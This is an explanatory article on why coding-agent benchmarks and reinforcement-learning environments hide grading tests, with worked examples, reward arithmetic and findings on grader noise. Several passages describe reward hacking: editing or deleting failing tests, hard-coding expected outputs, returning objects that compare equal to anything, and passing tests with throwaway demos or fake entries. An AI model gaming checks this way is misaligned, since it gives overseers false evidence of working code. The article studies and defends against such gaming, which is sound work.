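# Withholding grading tests so that coding agents must build their own checks

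## Coding tasks, grading tests and what the agent can see

A coding agent is a language model that works on software through tools. It reads files, runs commands, edits code and submits the result when it judges the work finished. For most coding tasks, the people who evaluate or train the agent check the result by running tests, which are short programs that call the code with a known input and compare its output with the correct one. The tests that determine the agent's score or reward are called grading tests.

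The designer of a coding task can let the agent read and run the grading tests, or withhold them until it has submitted its work. If the agent has the tests, it can keep changing its code until they all pass. Otherwise, it has to work out from the task description what needs checking, then write and run those checks itself. Environments for training coding agents commonly withhold the tests, and some developers rely on this to teach agents to check their own work.

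### One task from start to finish

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built coding tasks from the history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (code changes that a contributor proposes and a project's maintainers review) and kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's test files. The edits to test files in each pull request became the grading tests, and the remaining edits became the reference solution. A model attempting the task gets the text of the issue, which serves as the specification, and a snapshot of the code from before the pull request, but not the grading tests or the reference solution.

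Jimenez and colleagues sorted the tests by running them on the snapshot twice, once without the reference solution and once with it. A test that fails the first time and passes the second is a fail-to-pass test, which checks for the requested change. A test that passes both times is a pass-to-pass test, which checks behaviour that the change should not affect. They discarded any candidate without a fail-to-pass test, and 2,294 tasks remained after the whole procedure. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so often only one test, which the agent has never read, checks for the requested change.

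The models in the 2023 experiments had no tools. They received the issue and some retrieved files in a prompt and replied with a patch (a file listing the lines to add and remove), so they could not have tested anything, whether or not the grading tests were hidden. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave one of their agents a bash terminal and a file editor. The agent in *R2E-Gym* (2025) has both of these and a search tool. The terminal matters most here because it lets the agent run the project's code, the project's existing tests and any code the agent writes itself.

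After the agent finishes, the SWE-bench grading procedure resets the project to the original snapshot, installs it, adds the grading tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. The task counts as solved only if all fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass, and a test missing from the results counts as a failure. Training systems do much the same. *Sandman* (2026) describes a production system in which the trainer extracts the agent's patch and applies it in a second sandbox, an isolated copy of the task's environment that the agent never worked in. Any other changes the agent made in its own sandbox are not carried over.

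SWE-bench established the convention of hiding the fail-to-pass tests from the agent. Its data format has a field for the "unseen tests", and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which presented a subset of 500 tasks that software developers had screened, says, "The tests are not shown to the agent." OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that subset in February 2026, but the format has long been used beyond the benchmark. Pan and colleagues ran SWE-bench's extraction script on other projects and obtained 2,438 training tasks from 11 of them. Getting the old code to run took roughly 200 hours of human annotation and 10,000 hours of processor time. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, kept the format but had experts write 1,000 new repository tasks, with specifications that list edge cases, exact interfaces and what must stay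 unchanged.

Designers can also build a task by deleting functionality from a working project. In *CodeMidas* (2026), the agent has to restore what was deleted. The designers also remove the original tests for that functionality, and compiled files and cached copies that could reveal the deleted code. They keep the packages, test fixtures and build scripts that the agent needs to run what it writes.

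### A worked example: parsing durations

Suppose a small Python library already has a function, `format_duration`, that turns 5400 seconds into the text "1h30m". The specification for the task reads:

> Add `parse_duration(text)`, the reverse of `format_duration`. It returns the number of seconds in a duration such as "1h30m". Each of the units h, m and s is optional. Ignore spaces. Raise `ValueError` if the text is not a duration.

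There are four fail-to-pass tests, all of which fail at first because the function does not exist:

| Input | Correct result |
|---|---|
| `"1h30m"` | 5400 |
| `"90s"` | 90 |
| `" 1h 30m "` | 5400 |
| `"1h30x"` | `ValueError` |

The library's existing tests of `format_duration` serve as pass-to-pass tests.

The specification covers all four cases, though it gives only the first as an example. It also gives the function's name, which nobody could be expected to guess. For that reason, Jimenez and colleagues threw out tasks whose tests call a function that first appears in the reference solution.

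Suppose the agent's first draft accepts only a number followed by "h" and a number followed by "m", and returns 0 for any other text. It handles "1h30m" correctly. It wrongly returns 0 for "90s" and for the version with spaces, and it returns 0 for "1h30x" when it should raise an error. The draft therefore passes one of the four hidden tests. Whether the agent finds this out before submitting depends on what it can see.

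### Levels of access to the grading tests

Hiding the content of the tests (the inputs and expected results) and withholding their verdicts (whether a submission passed or failed) are separate decisions. An agent that cannot open the test file still gets a good deal of guidance if the grader returns a verdict after each attempt.

| Level of access | Content the agent can read | Verdicts before final submission | Can the agent alter the tests that count? |
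|---|---|---|---|
| Readable and editable | All | All | Yes |
| Read-only | All | All | No |
| Verdicts without content | None | Some or all | No |
| Visible sample, rest held back | The sample | For the sample | At most the sample |
| Nothing until grading | None | None | No |

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives agents full access to the tests by default, because developers in ordinary software work can usually read and change their unit tests. With the duration task, the agent would open the test file, find "90s", the stray spaces and "1h30x", and repair its draft until all four tests passed. This may well produce a good parser, but the agent could also delete the tests it fails or change the expected value for "90s" to 0.

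Read-only access prevents those edits. Zhong and colleagues implemented it by restoring any modified tests before scoring, so changing them doesn't help the agent. The agent can still read the expected results, though, and a line such as `if text == "90s": return 90` would pass the second test without parsing seconds.

How much an agent learns from verdicts alone depends on how detailed they are. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) compared a bare message that verification had failed with one that named the failing test. After the bare message, the duration agent would have to search the specification for what it had missed, whereas a message naming `test_stray_spaces` would more or less give it the answer. If the agent may submit many times and the grader reports how many tests passed, it can also try changes and keep those that raise the count, without understanding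 why they do. Zhong and colleagues allow up to ten submissions per run with feedback on the failed tests, which is realistic for some settings but gives the agent much more information than it would have without feedback.

A designer can show the agent some test cases and withhold the rest. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking (raising the measured reward without doing the task as specified), the agent's directory contains the problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases and a script that runs them, all of which it can edit. The designers remove a random 30% of the original cases, up to ten, and do not tell the agent that these exist. In the duration task, a designer might show the agent "1h30m" and "90s" and withhold the other two cases. The agent would discover that its draft cannot handle seconds, but it would learn nothing about spaces or invalid input.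 A parser that hard-coded the two visible answers would pass the visible cases and fail the withheld ones.

At the strictest level, the agent sees neither the tests' content nor their verdicts until it has submitted. Tests withheld this way are hidden tests in the full sense. Cuadron and Gupta's main benchmark uses them. It gives the agent a specification, the repository and a tool for submitting, and the agent submits once it believes it has met the specification. They call a submission that fails its hidden tests a silent miss. If the duration agent tries "1h30m", gets 5400 and submits, the result is a silent miss. Its one check gave the correct result, and nothing in the environment tells it about the three failures.

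### What remains when the tests are hidden

Even under full hiding, an agent can run the repository's existing tests. Pass-to-pass tests often come from that same suite, so the agent can check much of the regression half of its grade directly, though how much varies by environment. In the tasks of Mehta and colleagues, the pass-to-pass tests come from the repository's own suite, but about half the tasks also use hidden tests written by the task's author. In those tasks, passing the visible suite does not guarantee that nothing broke. *CodeMidas* entirely removes the tests closest to the requested functionality.

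The agent can also execute code. In a bug-fixing task, this lets it reproduce the reported failure before the fix and confirm afterwards that the failure is gone. It can also write its own tests, either in a proper test file or in a short temporary script. Some designers explicitly ask for this. The prompt for the code agent in *ProRL Agent* (2026) instructs it to verify candidate solutions with tests before submission, and the trainer then computes the reward from hidden test cases.

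The agent has no oracle, meaning a reference solution or other authority on the right answer, so it has to get the expected results from somewhere else. For the duration task, a natural approach is a round-trip test, in which the agent formats a number of seconds with the existing function, parses the text and checks whether the same number comes back. The draft parser passes with 5400 but fails with 90, which the formatter turns into "1m30s" and the draft parses as 0. The agent has then found a real fault without knowing anything about the grader.

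The round trip has limits that the agent may not notice. The formatter never produces stray spaces or nonsense, so no number of round trips will cover what the third and fourth hidden tests check. To cover those cases, the agent has to write checks from the specification's instructions "Ignore spaces" and "Raise `ValueError`". An agent that writes many tests may still omit these checks, depending on how it chooses its tests.

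Withholding material works only if the agent cannot get it some other way. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) hides the repository's history while the agent works and restricts its network access, since the agent could find the answer through either.

### Reinforcement learning on these tasks

In training, the grading tests also determine how the model changes. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first action to the submission. The trainer runs the grading tests on each rollout and converts the results into a numerical reward. In reinforcement learning, the trainer adjusts the model so that actions from high-reward rollouts become more likely and actions from low-reward rollouts become less likely. A simpler method can also use the tests to filter training data. Pan and colleagues did this when they fine-tuned a model on 491 passing attempts by stronger models.

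The most common reward is all or nothing. In *SWE-Master* (2026), the reward is 1 if the patch passes every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test and 0 otherwise. Du and colleagues also give a single pass-or-fail reward at the end. Mehta and colleagues give partial credit equal to the fraction of requested checks that the solution passes, but the reward drops to 0 if any pass-to-pass test fails. The draft duration parser earns 0 under the all-or-nothing rule, but with partial credit it earns 0.25, or 0 if the agent has also broken `format_duration`.

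A reward on its own gives little idea of how good an attempt was, since an easy task yields high rewards to almost any attempt. Several current methods, among them group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), therefore run a group of rollouts on the same task and compare them with one another. The result is the group-relative advantage. For rollout *i* with reward *R*<sub>i</sub>, it is

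*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*R*<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose eight agents attempt the duration task under the all-or-nothing rule and two of them pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each successful rollout gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failed one about −0.6. The trainer reinforces what the model did in the two successes and discourages what it did in the six failures. If all eight rollouts had earned the same reward, every advantage would have been zero and the task would have contributed nothing to the update.

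The advantage applies to everything the model generated in a rollout, including any tests it wrote. Mehta and colleagues leave tool outputs out of the calculation, so the model learns to write and run a test but not to produce the test's printed result. An agent that checked for stray spaces, found the fault and fixed it receives credit for both the check and the fix.

During a training rollout, the agent never learns which hidden tests it failed, and it does not remember the result in its next attempt. But the result determines the reward used to update the model's parameters, so over many tasks the model can adapt to the kinds of things hidden tests tend to check.

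### Why designers hide the tests

Designers hide grading tests for three reasons: to get a valid score, to prevent tampering and to push the agent to test its own work. A setup that serves one of these goals may do little for another.

A valid score depends on the tests being a fair sample of the code's behaviour. Four test inputs represent every duration a user might type, and passing them is good evidence about the others only if the agent did not fit its code to those four. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares training on a benchmark's problems and solutions to giving students the questions before the exam. Letting the agent see the grading tests during the attempt raises a similar problem. Holding back some of the tests, as in *EvilGenie*, solves much of this problem, because those tests remain a fair check even if the agent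 fits its code to the visible ones.

Tampering covers more than editing the test file. Zhong and colleagues gave agents tests that contradicted the specification, so that any pass had to involve a violation, and sorted the violations into four types. In terms of the duration task, the agent could:

- change the test for "90s";
- recognise the input "90s" and return a stored answer;
- return an object whose comparison operator has been rewritten so that it counts as equal to anything;
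- keep a record of earlier calls and vary the result accordingly.

Protecting the files, or grading in a fresh sandbox with clean copies of the tests, prevents the first. The second requires knowing what the test contains, so hiding the tests helps. Hiding is less effective against the object that equals everything, because an agent could in principle submit one without having read any tests. It makes such tricks harder to tailor to the tests and to try out, but the grader itself still has to be robust.

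Pushing agents to test their own work is mainly a reason to hide tests during training. Mehta and colleagues list hidden graders among the properties that affect what agents can learn from their tasks, because the agent cannot write code to fit visible cases and has to decide for itself what to check. For this purpose, withholding the test results matters as much as hiding the tests. If the test file were hidden but the grader returned a list of failures after every submission, the agent could not edit the tests and the score would be reasonably well protected, at least for a few submissions, but the agent would no longer need to do its own checking. If checking the requirements itself leads an agent to more complete solutions, reinforcement learning should favour rollouts that include such checks because they earn more reward, and this creates the pressure to self-test.

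Benchmark designers can have a related reason to withhold verdicts. Cuadron and Gupta do so because a developer who leaves an agent unattended gives it no verdicts either, and they want to measure whether the agent can tell that its own work is correct. Their benchmark does not train the model, so it measures an ability that a training environment of the same design would be meant to create.

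## Why a hidden grader makes self-testing pay

Hiding the grading tests can teach an agent to test its own work only if that testing raises its reward. That depends on how often the agent's tests catch real mistakes and how much harm their false alarms do. A small calculation with hypothetical numbers shows the tradeoff.

### The value of one check

Suppose an agent has written a patch and, before submitting it, writes and runs one test. If the test passes, the agent submits the patch unchanged. If the test fails, the agent may revise the patch. A patch counts as right here if it passes the hidden tests, since passing them determines the reward.

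| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the first patch is right | 0.6 |
| *s* | Chance that the self-written test fails on a wrong patch | 0.5 |
| *f* | Chance that it fails on a right patch | 0.1 |
| *r* | Chance that the agent repairs a wrong patch after a true alarm | 0.6 |
| *d* | Chance that a false alarm leads the agent to break a right patch | 0.3 |

One round of testing changes the success rate by

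(1 − *p*)·*s*·*r* − *p*·*f*·*d*.

In 1,000 attempts, 600 first patches are right and 400 are wrong. The test fails on 200 of the wrong patches, and the agent repairs 120 of those. It also fails on 60 of the right patches, and the agent breaks 18 of those. The net gain is 102 successes, which raises the success rate from 0.60 to about 0.70.

A false alarm can lead an agent to break correct code. Suppose a duration parser is already correct. The agent notices that `format_duration` never produces more than 59 seconds, so it writes a test that expects "75s" to raise an error, although the specification has no such limit. The test fails, the agent changes the parser to reject large numbers of seconds, and the parser now fails the hidden test for "90s". *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) documents a real case in a program that lists a directory's contents. A generated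 test wrongly required the directory's own name to appear in the list. The model added a fake entry to pass that test, which made the previously working program fail the benchmark's functional check.

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) gives the same balance for any step that revises an existing answer, with one correction rate in place of *s*·*r* and one corruption rate in place of *f*·*d*. The balance is an accounting identity, so only the rates can be disputed. Revision raises accuracy if the correction rate exceeds the corruption rate multiplied by *p*/(1 − *p*). That multiplier is 3 when the first answer is right 75% of the time and 19 when it is right 95% of the time. With the illustrative rates of 0.30 for correction and 0.03 for corruption, testing stops raising accuracy once *p* reaches about 0.91.

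This matters for strong models. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that a model that is usually right has few errors to fix and many correct answers to spoil. Reitich reanalyses an earlier experiment by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 maths problems correctly, leaving only nine to fix. After it reviewed its own answers, 183 were correct.

An agent can also test more than once. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models repeated rounds with fixed rates and finds that accuracy approaches a ceiling. With the illustrative values, a second round would bring success to 0.77, and the ceiling would be 0.91. But the theory assumes that each round's context includes only the model's latest answer. A coding agent usually has much of its earlier work in context, and its next test may well miss a mistake that an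 earlier one missed.

### When the test repeats the code's mistake

If *s* is 0.1 and everything else stays the same, the test fails on only 40 of the 400 wrong patches. The agent repairs 24 of them but still breaks 18 correct patches, so success rises only from 0.600 to 0.606 and the gain is nearly gone.

A value this low is plausible because the patch and the test come from the same reading of the task. An agent that doesn't notice that each unit is optional will write a parser that requires both hours and minutes, then test it with "2h15m". *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a bug appears only when a function receives an empty list. The agent overlooks the empty list, so it fixes and tests only the ordinary case. Writing more tests may not help, because the agent can repeat the same oversight in all of them.

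Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured something close to *s*. They had five language models write tests for short Python tasks that the models had solved incorrectly. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when the faulty code was already in the conversation as the model's own answer, and 25% when the same model wrote them in a fresh session from the task description alone. Neither the number of tests nor how much code they ran explained the gap, and prompting the models to reason step by step did not close it. In a related comparison, adding the task description when the models already had the code made a difference of only 1.9 percentage points, which suggests that the models based the expected results in their tests largely on the code.

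Those detection rates probably understate how well agents catch ordinary mistakes, because Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately kept the faults that were hardest to expose. Even so, the formula gives a gain of 1.6 points at a 14% detection rate and 4.2 points at 25%. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) also found that few tests exposed bugs. Of the tests that models wrote after seeing buggy code, 3.0% exposed the bug and 3.8% treated it as correct.

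Self-testing can also lower an agent's success rate. Tao and colleagues had one agent write a test and a separate repair agent use the result to revise its patch up to five times. On SWE-bench Verified, the repair agent solved 61.2% of tasks with no test, 57.3% with tests from the same base model, and 65.3% with tests from a stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol. The test writer never saw the patch, so poor tests caused the loss even though the two agents did not share a session. When the grader is hidden, the reward therefore favours self-testing only to the extent that the agent's tests are good enough.

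### When the agent can run the grader

If the agent can run the grading tests before it submits, every wrong patch triggers an alarm and no right patch does, so *s* is 1 and *f* is 0. With *r* still at 0.6, the agent repairs 240 of the 400 wrong patches and success reaches 0.84. A self-written test gives the agent no further information about its reward, but it may still help it diagnose a failure, for example by isolating the faulty function. If that raised *r* to 0.8, success would reach 0.92, but the agent would not have had to work out what needed checking.

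| What the agent can run | Success without its own test | Success with its own test |
|---|---|---|
| No grading tests, *s* = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| No grading tests, *s* = 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| The grading tests | 0.84 | 0.84, or more if the test helps diagnosis |

The agent succeeds most often when it has the grading tests, so hiding them lowers its success rate during training. But it also creates a difference in reward between rollouts where the agent tests its own code well and those where it doesn't.

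The value of 0.6 for *r* is generous. When Tao and colleagues let their repair agent use the results of the real fail-to-pass tests, its score rose from 61.2% to 69.4%. It recovered about 8 of the 39 points it had been missing, which implies an *r* of roughly 0.2. The same arithmetic for GPT-5.6-sol, which rose from 81.5% to 89.7%, gives about 0.44. At *r* = 0.2, the ten-point gain in the first example shrinks to about two. A model may know that its answer is wrong and still be unable to fix it. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), telling models whether their answers to multiple-choice questions were correct improved on ordinary self-reflection by 1.1 to 7.4 points, depending on the model.

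The success rate of 0.84 also counts only what the grader measures. *Building to the Test* (2026) reports that when the grader was available, agents asked for a software library passed the tests with a throwaway demo and left the library itself unused or missing. Without the grader, they stopped doing this but still built too little of the library.

There is some evidence that agents neglect their own checks when something else reports their failures. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026), agents wrote programs and improved them over several rounds in which they could see every failure. The instructions also asked for runtime checks to raise an alarm if a later change in the environment broke the program. In the arcade game Seaquest, the checks written by OpenAI's Codex agent missed 69% of such failures. When the instructions explained that the agent would be called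 back only if these checks raised an alarm, the checks in new programs missed 6%, so Codex had been able to write good checks but had not done so. This is only an analogy for what training might do, because the experiment changed the instructions rather than the reward, and three weaker open models still missed at least 84% in the second setting where Cao and colleagues tried the new instructions.

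### How the reward reaches the testing

The trainer assigns one advantage to the whole rollout, so it does not reward a test directly. *TRACE* (2026) explains that this kind of advantage ranks a successful rollout above failed ones but cannot distinguish its useful tool calls from redundant or harmful ones. Testing becomes more common only if rollouts that include it succeed more often than others on the same task.

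In one example, half of a large group of rollouts on the same task test their work with *s* = 0.5. Those that test succeed 70% of the time and the others 60%. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the average advantage is about +0.11 for the rollouts that test and −0.11 for the rest. But any single rollout receives +0.73 if it succeeds and −1.37 if it fails, whether it tested or not. The average difference in favour of testing is small compared with this variation, so it takes many rollouts to show. With *s* = 0.1, the average advantage of testing falls to 0.006, before counting grader errors or groups in which every rollout earns the same reward.

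When a rollout succeeds, the update reinforces useless tests as strongly as good ones. For example, it reinforces a script that calls `parse_duration("1h30m")` but never checks the result, and so cannot detect a wrong answer. *TRIAGE* (2026) gives a similar example from a simulated household task, in which the agent succeeded in 22 steps but spent most of the first 16 revisiting the same places. A hand audit found that about four steps were responsible for the success, but the standard method credits all 22.

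If empty tests are equally common in successful and failed runs, the training updates that encourage and discourage them cancel out over time. But they may be more common in successful runs, because an agent that finds the fix early has steps left to write a demonstration script. Such scripts could therefore correlate with success without contributing to it.

In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) show how much a model's tests improve when the only reward is for correct patches. They trained copies of one fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning, each with a different reward, then ran each copy's tests on the same set of correct and incorrect patches.

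| Training | Wrong patches rejected | Right patches accepted | Tasks solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 73.0% | 72.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward for correct patches only | 78.0% | 74.0% | 39.6% |
| Reward for the tests as well | 87.4% | 80.0% | 43.0% |

The reward for correct patches improved the tests on both counts, but it achieved only about a third of the full method's improvement in rejecting wrong patches. The full method runs the agent's test against patches known to be wrong and rewards the agent for each one it detects. It also gives extra credit to the assertions (the lines that compare a result with an expected value) that caught the wrong patches. When Mohsin and colleagues gave out the same amount of assertion credit but shuffled which assertions received it, the share of accepted patches that were correct fell from 41.7% to 31.5%.

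The patches in this comparison came from several sources, not just from the model that wrote the test. The rejection rates are therefore probably higher than *s* would be for an agent testing its own mistakes, because its test and patch can share a misreading.

### What the argument assumes

The agent must be able to derive the right checks from what it can see. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined this with a benchmark where agents extend a software feature over several stages and never see the hidden results. They sampled 60 stages in which the agent's own tests addressed every stated criterion and passed, but the hidden tests failed. The first expectation the code failed was explicit in a specification in 34 stages, followed from the specifications in 12, and followed from the starting code in 14. The agents had the information they needed in all 60 cases but missed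 it, so training might help.

Not every environment meets this condition. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) encourages the agent in one setting to write its own verification scripts before it may open the tests, partly to develop its ability to write tests. When the task is to implement a project's functionality, the paper gives the agent the test code, because passing would otherwise be exceptionally difficult. Self-testing earns no reward if the tests demand details that nobody could infer, because the agent cannot know to check for them.

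The agent must also act on failures. In *FeatureArc*, 367 stages, about one in seven, ended with the agent's last test failing. In 321 of these, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or already present, but it had checked this by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of them. The count leaves out failures that agents went on to fix, so it does not mean that they ignore most failures. Dismissing a failure was not always a mistake either, since 45% of the stages that ended this way passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour. In the formula, dismissing failures indiscriminately lowers both *r* and *d*, which removes most of the benefit of testing along with the harm.

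Testing uses up steps and context that the agent could use for the fix. In the first example, the gain would disappear if testing made about one attempt in seven run out of budget and fail. Mohsin and colleagues found that unguided self-review, in which the agent audits its own patch up to three times, solved 184 of 500 tasks in 189,371 steps, while a single-attempt procedure solved 189 in 41,332. Between 78% and 85% of the audits changed no code. A search that ran each test on both the original and the patched code, and gave no credit to tests that passed on both, solved 264 tasks in 132,697 steps. It also varied where the agent looked for the fault, so better testing accounts for only part of that result.

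Mehta and colleagues exclude rollouts that hit a length limit from the loss, so an agent that keeps testing until it reaches that limit isn't directly penalized.

Finally, the agent must already test some of the time, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in its rollouts. When Tao and colleagues trained a base model to write tests, it often produced invalid ones, and the reward stayed low and erratic. The reward rose steadily when they first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples from a stronger one. Whether a model meets this condition can also depend on the tasks. Mohsin and colleagues' base model reproduced the bug before editing in 94% of its attempts on SWE-bench Verified, but in only 7% on the harder SWE-bench Pro.

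### What should change during training

If a model already tests in nearly every rollout, the presence of a test no longer separates good rollouts from bad ones, but the cases the tests cover still vary. In the illustration, raising *s* from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 9.6 points to the success rate, while eliminating false alarms adds only 1.8. The reward should therefore mainly favour tests that can fail on the agent's own wrong patches, which requires cases drawn from the specification rather than from the code it has just written. Mehta and colleagues describe this kind of difference between their base and trained models, which both test often but choose different things to test.

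Counting test runs before and after training could miss such a change. A better measure is to run the model's tests against patches known to be wrong, or to compare the cases they cover with the requirements. The model might even test less as it improves, because a check is worth less when more first patches are right. With the other values unchanged, one check is worth 10 points when 60% of first patches are right, 3.6 points at 80% and 0.3 points at 90%.

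The most direct way to check the argument would be to train the same model twice on the same tasks, once with the grader hidden and once with it available. The number of tests the model writes from the specification should increase more when the grader is hidden. If it increased equally in both runs, something other than the hidden grader would be responsible.

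## What hiding the tests costs the training signal

Hiding the grading tests can make the training signal sparser and noisier. An agent without the tests solves fewer tasks, and on hard tasks often every rollout in a group gets zero reward, which leaves nothing to compare. The tests can also misgrade a solution, and an agent that never reads them cannot adjust to their errors.

### Groups with nothing to compare

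A group of rollouts that all earn the same reward adds nothing to the update. If each of *G* rollouts passes independently with probability *q*, an all-or-nothing reward gives them all the same result with probability

*q*<sup>G</sup> + (1 − *q*)<sup>G</sup>.

The first term is the chance that all the rollouts pass, and the second is the chance that they all fail. For groups of eight, Mehta and colleagues put the sum at 43% when *q* is 0.1 and 66% when *q* is 0.05. They keep these uniform groups in the batch. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, mentions an algorithm, DAPO, that filters them out. Either way, the trainer has already spent compute on the rollouts.

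Whether hiding the tests makes this worse depends on how hard the task is. The table compares a hard task with an easy one, using hypothetical pass rates. The easy task's rates come from the earlier example, 0.84 when an agent ran the grading tests and 0.70 when it relied on a fairly good test of its own.

| Task | Pass rate, tests visible | Uninformative groups | Pass rate, tests hidden | Uninformative groups |
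|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.20 | 17% | 0.05 | 66% |
| Easy | 0.84 | 25% | 0.70 | 6% |

On the hard task, hiding the tests raises the number of groups the trainer must run for each informative one from 1.2 to about 3. Larger groups would help, but bringing the uninformative share back to 17% would take about 35 rollouts per group. On the easy task, hiding the tests makes some rollouts fail, so more groups contain both passes and failures and are therefore informative. In general, hiding the tests reduces the share of uninformative groups if the pass rates with visible and hidden tests add up to more than 1.

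*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from an idealised model of GRPO. With a perfect grader, the improvement per step is proportional to [*q*(1 − *q*)]<sup>3/2</sup>, which is largest when the agent passes half the time. By that formula, hiding the tests makes learning about six times slower on the hard task and nearly twice as fast on the easy one. If *q* is zero, the model predicts no learning, because there is no success to reinforce. But the formula covers only how fast the pass rate rises. With visible tests, an agent may improve quickly by getting better at satisfying them, which is not the skill that hiding them is meant to teach.

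### Longer rollouts

Self-testing also takes compute. Du and colleagues report that the agent's own work takes up most of the time in a trial, while preparing the sandbox and running the grading tests add relatively little on average. When the agent writes and runs its own tests, it therefore lengthens the stage that already takes longest. A few rollouts also last much longer than the rest, so Du and colleagues start new rollouts as soon as others finish rather than hold up the whole batch.

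Each step of Mehta and colleagues' training run uses 128 rollouts, eight on each of 16 tasks, and a single rollout can fill a 262,144-token context. If every task had a pass rate of 0.05 and the reward were all or nothing, about 85 of those 128 rollouts would provide no training signal.

If self-testing made every rollout 25% longer, an informative group on the hard task would take about 3.1 times as much compute with hidden tests as with visible ones. On the easy task, the extra length would almost exactly offset the benefit of having fewer uninformative groups. But hiding tests doesn't necessarily lengthen rollouts, because an agent with visible tests also uses steps to run them and revise its code. The model that Mehta and colleagues trained used fewer steps after training than before on the two benchmarks where they counted steps.

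Long rollouts can also distort the reward. Rad and colleagues note that their training software gives zero reward to any attempt it cuts off at the length limit, so it systematically rejects some correct attempts. If agents that test more reach the limit more often, the rule penalises testing. Excluding these attempts from the update, as Mehta and colleagues do, removes the penalty but wastes the compute spent on them.

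### When the grader is wrong

A grader makes two kinds of error. Let α be the false-acceptance rate, the chance that it passes a solution that violates the specification, and let β be the false-rejection rate, the chance that it fails a solution that satisfies it. A correct solution earns the reward with probability 1 − β and an incorrect one with probability α, so the expected reward is

α + (1 − α − β) · P(correct).

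The α at the front is the same for every rollout, so it drops out when the trainer subtracts the group mean. The remaining factor, 1 − α − β, shrinks the measured benefit of any habit that makes solutions correct more often.

With a false-positive rate of α = 0.1 and a false-negative rate of β = 0.2, a difference in the chance of a correct solution produces only 0.7 times as large a difference in expected reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two rates as the default in its experiments with artificial noise. If self-testing raises the chance of a correct solution from 0.60 to 0.70, the expected reward rises only from 0.52 to 0.59. When half the rollouts test their work, the noise reduces their average advantage from about 0.11 to 0.07, and the trainer would need a little over twice as many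 rollouts to distinguish the benefit of self-testing from chance.

The same error rates do more harm on hard tasks. If only 5% of solutions are correct, 1,000 rollouts contain 50 correct solutions, of which 40 pass, and 950 incorrect ones, of which 95 pass. About 70% of the rewarded rollouts are therefore wrong, compared with 5% when 70% of solutions are correct. The noise also makes sparsity look less severe, because it lowers the share of uninformative groups from 66% to 31%, but most of that drop comes from wrong solutions that now pass.

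Rad and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on Python problems with unit tests and flipped some of the verdicts to measure the effect of random errors. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| α | β | 1 − α − β | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
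| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Training helped when the factor was clearly positive and ruined the model when it was negative. At a factor of 0.3, false acceptances did more damage than false rejections. In theory, random errors only slow learning, and a factor of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. The runs were too short to show whether noisy training eventually catches up. Rad and colleagues also predict a lower endpoint if the trainer adds a KL penalty, which holds the model close to its starting point. The theory can also fail. Gupta and Joshi cite a maths experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, although the factor was still 0.4.

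Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found more tolerance for noise when they trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems, with the fraction of tests passed as the reward. Reversing all the test results for a random 20% of groups of rollouts left the final score within one point of clean training, though the confidence interval allowed a loss of up to 2.9 points. This is a mild form of noise, because most groups keep the correct ranking. At a 10% error rate, the best score was 0.891 with whole-group reversals, 0.864 with reversals of individual rollouts and 0.854 with reversals of single test results, compared with 0.900 without noise. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

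### Why repeated errors do not average out

The errors in those experiments were drawn at random each time, whereas a faulty test makes the same mistake on every run. Suppose a hidden test for the duration parser requires a particular error message that the specification never mentions. A false-rejection rate of 0.2 could mean that the grader randomly rejects one correct solution in five, or that one task in five has a test like this. With random rejections, correct solutions still earn more than incorrect ones over many rollouts. With the faulty test, the grader always rejects correct parsers that lack the required message. If one of eight correct parsers happens to use that message, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. Training then reinforces the wording of the message, and more rollouts do not average out the error.

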